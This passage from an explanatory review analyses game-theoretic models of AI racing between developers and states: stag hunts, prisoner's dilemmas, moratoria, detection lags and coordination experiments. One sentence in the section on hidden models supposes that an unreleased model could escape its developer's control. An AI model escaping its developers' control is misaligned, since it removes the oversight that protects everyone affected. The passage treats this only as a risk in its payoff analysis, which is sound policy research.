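- Safety research depends on being able to stop. There is little point in discovering that a model is dangerous if competition forces its developer to continue. And if racing makes progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models.

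The first two arguments apply fairly well to a lone racer, but the third applies less well to a state with a secure lead, because that state could stop without falling behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate its rivals, a premise that Katzke and Futerman do not challenge. A state might need a long lead to dominate, and its rivals could prevent this by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could produce such a lead, but it would also make loss of control more likely, in which case no state would dominate.

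They show the effect of their arguments in four payoff matrices, which they intend only as rankings.

| Stage of the argument | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their opponents' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After the dangers of racing | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| After the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

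The dangers alone do not make the game a stag hunt, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract them only from the payoff for mutual racing. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and is better if the rival races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because, they argue, cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. Their case is stronger than this suggests, since most of the catastrophes they list could also happen to a lone racer. If they had lowered T, the lone racer's payoff, to 2 in the second row for that reason, the game would already have been a stag hunt.

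They also assume that one state's behaviour affects whether the other races, which a game of simultaneous choices leaves out. They argued in 2025 that there was not yet a race to AGI, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. An American decision to race could therefore start one. They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will, so they leave open whether restraint might be best whatever the rival does.

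### The RAND condition

Despite its title, the report by Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND finds a prisoner's dilemma only under a certain condition. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The model has four variables:

- A is the payoff to the country that gets there first.
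- B is the smaller payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets there first when its rival accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- *c* is a cost that both countries pay if either of them accelerates.

Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This is worth (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), and the price is *c*. Accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does if

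(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*

If *c* is larger than the left side, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and *x* = 0.2. The gain from accelerating is then 0.3 × 80 = 24.

| Shared cost *c* | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 50 | 26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | 20 | −4 | Stag hunt |

Because *x* is above zero, the gain is always less than half the difference between coming first and coming second. A shared cost of half that difference therefore rules out a prisoner's dilemma, even if a lone racer is almost certain to win. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate any of the variables or claim that most realistic values produce a prisoner's dilemma. They dismiss only other games, such as Chicken, as unrealistic. RAND wrote in its newsletter, *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025),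 that a prisoner's dilemma "could also play out" in this race, which is a fair summary.

A second version of the model adds the returns that countries earn before AGI arrives. Suppose each country keeps to one pace, and AGI has a 90% chance of not arriving in each round. The returns in each round then count for nine times as much as the final payoffs. With *c* = 10, mutual restraint becomes stable if a country earns at least 1.6 more per round at the baseline pace than by accelerating alone. With *c* = 40, the game stops being a stag hunt if a country earns about 1.8 more per round by accelerating alone than at the baseline pace. A country that fears catastrophe may therefore still race if racing is profitable enough before AGI arrives.

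### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, ask when a state would pause for purely selfish reasons. (Dung is among the co-authors, so this is not an entirely independent voice.) Each of two states either pauses to make its system as safe as possible or races. A race ends in one of three ways for a state:

- A safe win is worth 1.
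- A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the winner takes everything.
- A catastrophe costs both states C.

A system built by a state that paused is perfectly safe, while one built by a racing state causes catastrophe 15% of the time. Only the winner's system matters. The moratorium is temporary, so even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins.

One state may also have a lead, which improves its odds by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is. In the main example, with W = 1 and little uncertainty, two equal states each have a 50% chance if they make the same choice, and a state that races alone has about an 82% chance. The formulas then give the following results.

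| Leader's chance if both choose alike | Both race | Stag hunt | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

For equal states, mutual restraint is stable once catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. At the same 15% risk, the threshold in the previous section's model is 2.3, because a lone racer always wins in that model.

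As one state's lead grows, the range in which the game is a stag hunt narrows and eventually disappears. The leader has less to gain from taking risks, so at high enough C it pauses whatever the other state does. The laggard can then be sure of its rival's restraint but may still prefer to race. With the largest lead in the table, racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth a 15% risk of catastrophe unless catastrophe is bad enough. Assuring the laggard that the leader has paused would not help in that case, because the pause is the laggard's reason to race.

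A pause is easier to sustain when victory is less valuable. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the point at which equal states can sustain a pause drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about the technology also helps, because speed then does less to improve a state's odds.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers, the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration and the creation of AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government thinks catastrophe would be bad enough to justify giving up a chance of winning. They also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers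 still expect racing to be worth the risk.

### Why the models disagree

These authors mostly agree about the game theory but differ over what goes into the payoffs, including whether catastrophe can be worse than winning is good. Roussel and colleagues explicitly allow this, unlike an influential 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. If they had capped C at 1, equal states in their main example would always be in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues set no limit on *c*, so they can get either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman don't need this comparison, because a state that wants only to survive gains nothing by winning that it wouldn't also get from mutual restraint.

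In Abraham and colleagues' model, one racer is enough to cause a catastrophe, and both countries lose *c* even if the cautious one reaches superintelligence first. If the loss of 40 occurred only when both countries raced, lone racing would be worth 84, mutual restraint 60, holding back alone 36 and mutual racing 20, and the game would be Chicken. No value of *c* could then make it a stag hunt, because *c* would never reduce a lone racer's payoff.

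The models also differ on how much danger a second racer adds. In the RAND model it adds none, so a country always prefers to accelerate if its rival does. In the main example of Roussel and colleagues, the risk of catastrophe is about 12% if one of two equal states races and 15% if both do. Once catastrophe is more than about nine times as bad as winning is good, the extra three percentage points of risk outweigh the better odds of winning, and each state pauses whatever the other does. This assumes that the loser stops when the winner finishes. If the loser still built its own system with the same 15% risk, two racers would bring a total risk of about 28%, against 15% for one, and the threshold for pausing whatever the other does would be lower.

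## What changes when developers can speed up, slow down and watch each other?

In the models so far, each side makes one choice without knowing the other's. Real developers can change speed at any time, and they can see at least what their rivals release. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh allow for both. They find that restraint is possible in some cases where it would not be with a single choice, because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, provided it can do so quickly enough.

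### A race against a moving safety threshold

Their model works as follows:

- At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 to 1. A firm that races at full speed for one unit of time gains one unit of capability.
- A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research can cope with, rises at a steady rate *g* between 0 and 1. Neither firm can change *g*.
- There is no risk while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster may strike at any moment, at a rate called the hazard, which can rise with the distance above the threshold. Pausing there does not end the danger until safety catches up.
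- Disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, one unit of a firm's own progress raises the logarithm of its profits by α, and one unit of its rival's progress lowers it by β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance.
- Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, so a more patient firm has a lower *r*.

Pacing means that both firms advance at speed *g*, in step with safety, and run no risk. If they race, their lead over safety grows at a rate of 1 − *g*. Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard" to compare races in which the hazard rises in different ways. This is the constant hazard that would give endless racing from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does.

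In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. One unit of progress then multiplies a firm's own profits by about 7.4 and cuts its rival's to about 37% of what they were. The numbers are illustrative, and a unit of time does not correspond to any particular number of months.

### The three regions

Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem compares two plans. One is to race in every situation. The other is to pace when level with the rival at the threshold, race when behind, and let the rival catch up when ahead, unless doing so would give up too much. For each plan, they ask whether following it is a developer's best reply, from every possible position, to a rival who follows it too.

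| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting pacing is not possible |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing in every situation is not |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing mutual racing with mutual pacing. A firm that speeds up from a level start gains no lead, because its rival sees this and speeds up at once, so the firm is in effect choosing whether both race. Racing adds 1 − *g* to each firm's speed and (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of its profits. If the hazard is smaller than this increase in growth, both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. This is the game called Deadlock above, in which reassurance would not help.

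The upper cutoff concerns a firm that slows down alone. Suppose the firm is exactly at the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that will always race. By pacing, it can remove all the risk until the rival catches up, at a cost of (1 − *g*)α in profit growth. Above the upper cutoff, even this brief period of safety is worth the cost. A firm that is level with or behind a racing rival can't reduce the risk by slowing down, because the rival's system determines it, so the firm would only lose money.

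Between the cutoffs, the game is a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with an effective hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is 0.1 units ahead. If the leader races, its expected payoff is 0.3448 for each unit of its current rate of profit. If it paces until its rival catches up, and the rival keeps racing, its expected payoff is 0.3396. Racing is therefore the better reply to a rival that always races, but only by about 1.5%. If the rival joins in pacing once it has caught up, the leader's expected payoff from pacing is about 0.370 by their formula. So the leader should pace if it thinks the chance that its rival will join in is more than about 17%.

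But this stag hunt differs from the one in the earlier sections, where a developer preferred mutual restraint to racing alone. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 and the firms start level, mutual pacing is worth 0.4 to each. A firm would prefer to race alone if its rival went on pacing forever, because it would then get 0.417. It is deterred because the rival would not go on pacing. If each firm had to choose once and for all between racing and pacing, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, as it would be at any constant hazard between the two cutoffs. Premise 3 of the stag hunt argument holds in its original sense only above the upper cutoff. At a hazard of 1.5, for example, racing alone is worth 0.333, even against a rival that never responds.

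Restraint can therefore be stable even when premise 3 is false, much as Askell and colleagues suggested for repeated games. Fudenberg and Koh also show this for a wider class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds a certain ceiling. Both firms can pace forever if, at every point, each prefers this to mutual racing. Each threatens to race forever if either departs from the agreed path, and the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to racing. The firms impose this penalty on each other, so they need no regulator.

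### How soon must a rival's progress come to light?

The threat works only if a firm finds out that its rival has sped up. AI companies often have internal models more capable than those they have released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between developing a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no profits and creates no risk. A firm that races in secret builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. It keeps that lead permanently because both firms have the same top speed.

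With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers from the example, their formula for the value of secret racing becomes

(1 − e^(−2.4*L*))/2.4 + e^(−2.4*L*)/2.9

The first term is what the firm earns while its rival is still pacing, and the second is what it earns once both are racing. Pacing is worth 0.4. Racing in secret is worth the same when e^(−2.4*L*) is about 0.232, so *L* is about 0.61. Pacing can last only if secret progress is detected within that time. A lone racer's profits, if it survived, would grow about two and a half times over that period, so the firms in this example do not need instant detection.

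The lag also changes which game the firms are playing. Suppose each firm chooses between always racing and pacing until it sees its rival racing. The same assumptions give the following payoffs, where T is the payoff for always racing against a rival that starts out pacing, and S is that rival's payoff.

| Lag | R | T | P | S | Game | How sure a firm must be that its rival will pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
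| 0 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.345 | Stag hunt with nothing to lose | Any chance is enough |
| 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.316 | Stag hunt | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.284 | Stag hunt | 77% |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.410 | 0.345 | 0.258 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |

A firm loses nothing by trying restraint if it can see its rival race and join in immediately. The longer the lag before it can respond, the more the rival gains by cheating and the more the firm loses by being cheated. Pacing requires a lot of trust well before the lag is long enough to make it impossible.

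The permitted lag also depends heavily on the hazard. At a hazard of 0.6 it is only about 0.09, and at 0.99 it is about 1.5. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, since a firm would not want to race alone even if nobody ever found out. But mutual racing also remains possible at every lag. (The theorem rules out racing in every situation above the upper cutoff because a firm with a lead would want to slow down. Two firms that start level and both race never reach a position where one has a lead.)

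Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through embedded evaluators. Rivals need to know how far a firm has got and how fast it is moving. A company that publishes thorough safety reports on every model it releases, but nothing about the more capable one it is training, does little to shorten the lag before rivals learn of its progress.

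However, their treatment of hidden models leaves out the possibility that an internal model could escape its developer's control before release. If that could happen, a firm racing in secret would face the danger before it earned anything, so secret racing would be less attractive than in their analysis, though the rival would be in danger without knowing it.

Their top speed also never changes, so the permitted lag stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between two countries whose computing power keeps growing. In the main example, the trailing country starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have much more computing power if it broke the agreement. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so deterring a secret advance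 would take more monitoring. The agreement leaves both countries better off only until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32, and if it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but they suggest that openness sufficient at the start of a pause may not be enough later.

Publishing the research itself would go further than revealing progress. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), labs that immediately share every advance in capabilities slow down to the pace that is best for them as a group, since none can get ahead. Gan notes that real releases come with a delay, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. Most companies would find publishing their research much harder to accept than letting an outsider see their progress.

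### Faster safety research, patience and a late start

Faster safety research favours pacing because it reduces the speed advantage of racing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.9 is then above both, and pacing no longer depends on detection. But Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold. The danger then builds slowly because racing firms move away from the threshold slowly.

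Patience helps only if racing becomes more dangerous over time. The discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, but when the hazard rises, a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages of the race. In the rising-hazard version of the example, lowering the discount rate *r* from 3 to 2 raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.12, which is above the upper cutoff. A firm that must satisfy impatient investors might therefore race where a more patient one would pace, even if both agreed about the danger.

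Firms also have to start pacing early enough, because if they wait until the danger is obvious, they may no longer want to. Firms already above the threshold must first pause until safety catches up, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other will do this only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold, which limits the pause to about 0.12 units of time. Beyond that point, both would rather race forever, although both would have preferred to pace had they started at the threshold.

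### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studied a simpler race two months earlier. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and it can never restart. Only further development creates risk, so the danger ends once both firms have stopped.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past a certain ceiling, which is the point where a firm would want to stop if its rival had just stopped. A firm at the ceiling knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. Neither firm therefore has reason to continue for fear of the other, so endless racing is not an equilibrium. The same argument works for more than two firms, because each one that stops leaves fewer still racing, until the last has no reason to go on. But the ceiling may still be high, and the more a firm's profits depend on being ahead of its rival, the further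 both will go.

If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, endless racing can again be an equilibrium. In one example, each firm gets 10 if both stop together, 1.18 if both race forever, and 0.74 if it stops while its rival never does. A firm that races forever while its rival has stopped would get only 1.67, so the game is a stag hunt even if neither firm can respond to the other. Endless racing remains an equilibrium if news that a rival has stopped takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average. If the news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

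This assumes that each firm is sure its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a firm that thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that will never stop. If news takes two units of time on average, the same example gives three levels of trust:

- If each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both race until disaster strikes.
- Between about 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria.
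- Above about 17%, endless racing becomes unlikely if both firms are in fact rational. If each sees a 50% chance that the other is rational, the probability that they race forever is below 5%.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth so much more than anything else in this example.

More openness can also make cooperation harder here. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. Both can stop at once if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If it arrives somewhat faster, each firm would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Cooperation becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.56, because it is then worth stopping first and waiting for the rival to notice. Small improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm when firms barely trust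 each other. In the September model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, but that model has no crazy types, so it doesn't show whether the problem would disappear if firms could restart.

A firm that can restart after stopping loses less by trying restraint, and it can threaten to race if its rival cheats. But its own promise to stop is less credible, and the argument for a ceiling no longer works. Pausing an AI project is usually closer to this reversible case, since a company that stops training a model still has its staff, data centres and code.

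*Racing to Ruin* also considers what happens if existing systems remain dangerous after development stops. A firm should then stop only if continuing would add enough to the danger. If the risk is already severe but no longer rising, stopping achieves little and the firm has less of a future to protect, so a more dangerous technology can lead to a longer race.

### More firms, disputed risks and selfish motives

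The September model has only two firms, while several companies are competing to build the most advanced AI. In Gan's model of racing labs, each lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the danger, measured as the hazard added up over the whole period, by at least 5.0 percentage points with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. The threshold rises because each extra lab is another rival to take customers from, and because each lab then takes account of a smaller share of the total danger. This assumes that total danger stays the same when the same research effort per lab is spread over more labs. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may race less hard as their number grows, though the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

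Gan's labs would all be better off under a common rule that slowed everyone down. With three labs, the rule would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75%, which the scenario assumes, to 6%. But a voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up while the others kept to it. If one lab alone slowed to the pace the rule would set, the other two would slow slightly, and the probability would fall only to 57%. Gan's labs choose only once how much of their computing power to devote to research, and they cannot watch or respond to one another. The result is therefore close to what Fudenberg and Koh's firms would face if secret racing never came to light. It doesn't show that three or four labs would fail to cooperate if they could respond to one another, but each would have more rivals to watch, and a single cheat could restart the race for all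 of them.

Fudenberg and Koh also assume that both firms know the hazard and the position of the safety threshold. Real developers disagree about both. In the example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 prefers mutual racing to pacing, so it will race even if its rival puts the hazard at 0.9 and each can see everything the other does. Disagreement about the threshold could also cause a race by accident, because a firm that believes safety research has advanced further than its rival thinks it has could speed up in good faith and appear to be cheating.

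Their assumption that firms care only about profit makes restraint harder. They note that firms that weighed the harm to everyone else would pace in more cases and race in fewer. The people who run AI companies would themselves die in the worst disasters, which could matter more to them than lost profits.

But firms that cooperate for profit may not choose the safest arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh find that for some hazards between the two cutoffs, if a firm's own progress raises its profits fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both expect to earn more than by pacing, though they run a risk of disaster that pacing would avoid.

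## Why would developers who prefer mutual restraint still race?

Two developers who both prefer mutual restraint to racing alone can still race, because neither can be sure what the other will do. In a stag hunt, the four payoffs determine how sure a developer needs to be of the other's restraint before choosing restraint itself.

### The belief threshold

Let *q* be the probability that a developer gives to its rival holding back. Askell and colleagues' condition for holding back, with *q* in place of *p*, rearranges to

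*q*(R − T) > (1 − *q*)(P − S)

R − T is what the developer gains by holding back if its rival does too, and P − S is what it loses by holding back if its rival races. Solving for *q* gives the belief threshold:

*q* > (P − S)/((P − S) + (R − T))

In the stag hunt worked out earlier, R was 50, T was 40, P was −10 and S was −30. Compared with racing, holding back gains 10 if the rival also holds back and loses 20 if the rival races. A developer should therefore race if it is less than 67% (20/30) sure that its rival will hold back, even though both prefer mutual restraint. With five rivals acting independently, and a single racer enough to spoil restraint, the developer would have to be about 92% sure of each.

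A developer with no idea what its rival will do might put *q* at one half. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called an equilibrium risk dominant if its action is the better choice at that belief, and *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) uses the same definition. Racing is therefore risk dominant when the belief threshold is above one half, which happens when P − S is larger than R − T. Mutual restraint is still "payoff dominant", meaning that both players get more from it than from mutual racing. Harsanyi and Selten thought rational players would generally choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when the two criteria conflict.

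The more dangerous a developer thinks racing is, the less it needs to trust its rival. Suppose the probability of catastrophe, *p*, is the same whether one developer races or both do, V and C are still 100, and *r* is 50. The belief threshold is then (1 − *p*)/(3*p*).

| Probability of catastrophe | Gain from holding back if the rival does (R − T) | Loss from holding back if the rival races (P − S) | Belief threshold |
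|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2 | 37 | 95% |
| 30% | 10 | 35 | 78% |
| 40% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 33% |

(The 30% row requires more trust than the worked example because there a second racer raised the danger to 40%, which made joining a race less attractive.)

A developer that only just satisfies premise 3 therefore needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back. If catastrophe were ten times worse, with C at 1,000, a 10% risk would lower the threshold to 43%. So the stag hunt argument is much stronger for developers who strongly prefer not to race alone than for those who only slightly prefer not to.

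### How fear feeds on itself

A developer's trust in its rival should depend on how much the rival trusts it, since the rival faces the same choice. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited (getting S) was the strongest force against cooperation. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. States also have to worry about the future, because a government that wants peace can't bind its successors. Companies have the same problem, because a chief executive who might be replaced can't bind a successor either.

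Precautions can make a race more likely. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, which Jervis called the "security dilemma." Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any rival's coast or cut off its colonies. An AI company might likewise buy extra computing power only to be able to respond if a rival raced, but to the rival this would look much like preparing to race.

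Jervis suspected that such spirals happen partly because the people in them don't understand them. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, showed that rational players can also end up in one. In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Each government almost certainly prefers that neither side arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small chance that its cost is so low that it would arm whatever the other did. They found that even a very small chance of this can be enough to make both governments arm.

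The same reasoning applies to developers who don't know each other's estimates of the danger. For example, with the payoffs behind the table above, each developer might know only that its rival's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 24% to 44%.

1. A developer whose estimate is below 25% would rather race alone than join in mutual restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. There is a 5% chance that the rival is like this.
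2. Every developer must therefore allow at least a 5% chance that its rival will race. That is too much for a developer whose estimate is between 25% and 26%, which needs to be more than 95% sure of its rival. It races too, and the chance that a rival will race rises to about 10%.
3. Each developer can work this out, so each must now allow for a 10% chance. That is too much for anyone whose estimate is below 27%, and the chance rises to 15%.
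4. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise it to 21%, 28%, 38%, 56% and then 95%.
5. Even a developer whose estimate is 44%, which needed to be only 42% sure of its rival, now expects the rival to race. So everyone races.

The developers arrive at racing by reasoning alone, before either has done anything to alarm the other. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though all of the possible developers prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and 95% of them prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

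### When the chain breaks

If the estimates ranged from 24% to 60% instead, the chain would stop with only about 6% of developers racing. Fewer developers would be close to the borderline, so fear would push fewer new ones into racing each round. Baliga and Sjöström call the general requirement for the chain to reach everyone the "multiplier condition". Let *d* be the loss from being unarmed while the other side arms, and F(*c*) the probability that a government's cost of arming is *c* or less. The condition is that F(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*. A government with cost *c* that expects everyone with a lower cost to arm has an expected loss of F(*c*)*d* from staying unarmed. If that loss is at least *c*, it arms too.

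The condition requires considerable uncertainty. A few aggressive governments would not be enough to start the spiral if almost all governments had costs close to a value that everyone knew, or if no governments fell between the aggressive and the peaceful ones. The "crazy types" in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* do not start such a spiral, because all the rational firms in that model are alike and none is borderline.

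Unravelling also requires distrust on both sides. Baliga and Sjöström show that restraint can survive if everyone knows one player's true preferences. Suppose everyone in the example knew that one developer's estimate was 35%. That developer needs to be only 62% sure that its rival will hold back, so a 5% chance of meeting a committed racer would not make it race. The rival could work this out and would hold back too, unless its own estimate was below 25%. Public estimates like those of Amodei and Musk do not by themselves provide this knowledge, because a rival would have to believe they were sincere, and they do not cover how dangerous the speaker thinks racing alone would be.

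Baliga and Sjöström assume that one side's cost reveals nothing about the other's. That assumption fits governments with different domestic politics better than AI developers, who read much of the same research and whose estimates probably rise and fall together. But shared information does not remove the problem. In a model by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, which Baliga and Sjöström compare with their own, both players observe the same payoffs with small errors, and each ends up choosing the risk-dominant action in the game it thinks it sees. If that result carried over to the table above, developers would race when they put the danger below 40% and hold back when they put it higher.

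The most important assumption is that both sides choose simultaneously. A firm that can respond immediately when its rival races loses nothing by trying restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example of pacing. Jervis likewise argued that a state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to defect out of fear, because it can wait to see what the other does. In the 1949–50 debate he describes over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to wait. Advocates of the programme thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". People who think a lead of a few months in AI would be decisive make a similar claim about S, and if they are right, a developer can't safely wait to see what its rival does.

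### Large groups and fixed pairs

Experiments have tested whether people behave this way. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best known, in which students at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16, each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) gives the full design. In each round, a student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

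This is a stag hunt with seven equilibria, one for each effort level, and everyone is best off if all choose 7. The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% were choosing 1. The experimenters then made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, and by the fifth round 96% chose it. When effort became costly again, it collapsed even faster than before, with 84% choosing 1 within five rounds. The students clearly understood how to earn the most and had just seen nearly everyone do it, but they still didn't trust one another to choose 7 once that choice could leave them worse off.

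Students from the same sessions then played in pairs. Of those who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Among those who changed partners every round, choices varied without a clear trend.

The belief threshold helps to explain the difference. Suppose a student considers only efforts of 7 and 1. Choosing 7 gains 60 cents if nobody else chooses 1 and loses 60 cents if somebody does, so the student must be more than 50% sure that nobody will. That requires being more than 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of 14 others if they choose independently. The pairs who changed partners had the same threshold as those who did not, however, so having only one partner was not enough by itself. A student with a permanent partner could accept a low payoff in one round to show willingness to choose 7, and benefit from it later.

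Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* (2006) reports that several other teams reproduced the collapse, in some cases with groups as small as six, which is about the number of companies near the front of AI development. But it also describes an experiment by Roberto Weber in which groups that started small and grew slowly could keep their high effort, provided that each newcomer knew the group's history.

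### How the payoffs shift play

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001) studied three stag hunts between two players. In all three, hunting the stag together paid each player 45 and hunting it alone paid nothing. In the first, second and third games, hunting hares together paid 40, 20 and 12, and hunting a hare while the other player hunted the stag paid 35, 40 and 42. In each game, hunting the stag pays more on average only if the other player is more than 80% likely to hunt it too, but the penalty for guessing wrong is more than three times as large in the first game as in the third. For each game, eight groups of eight students played 75 rounds with partners who changed at random. Devetag and Ortmann report that larger penalties made play settle sooner and made students respond more strongly to their experience in earlier rounds.

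A follow-up by Dubois and colleagues, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* (2012), tested the size of the penalty separately from the riskiness of the two choices. Raising the penalty alone did not change how often students hunted the stag. But they chose the hare much more often when its payoffs varied less relative to the stag's. The threshold at which the two choices break even was again 80% throughout, so it cannot explain this difference. In the AI example, the payoff from holding back varies by 80 points depending on what the rival does, while the payoff from racing varies by only 50. A cautious developer might therefore find racing attractive even if it is fairly confident that its rival will hold back.

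Dal Bó and colleagues varied the threshold. In each of 15 rounds, students at Brown University played 16 stag hunts at once with a new partner. In every game, each player earned 90 if both hunted stag and 60 if both hunted hare, while the other two payoffs varied between games. Six of the games show the pattern.

| Belief threshold | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
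| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 91% | 40% | 9% |

The fifth game has the same threshold as the worked example about AI. Nearly half the students began by hunting the stag, but after 15 rounds nine in ten were hunting hares. In five of these six games, students moved further towards whichever choice was already more common as they gained experience. The exception was the game with the 47% threshold, where a majority for the stag turned into a majority for the hare. Dislike of gambling does not seem to explain the result, since behaviour was much the same when the experimenters paid in lottery tickets, a method that should make people indifferent to risk.

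But risk dominance did not reliably predict what a particular group would do. In one game with a 43% threshold, more than 90% of students in one session came to hunt the stag, while fewer than 20% did in another. When Dal Bó and colleagues had other students play only the game with the 62% threshold, instead of all 16 games, stag hunting became more common with experience and reached high levels. They also pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 participants and found several sessions in which everyone was hunting the stag by the eighth round, even though the hare was risk dominant.

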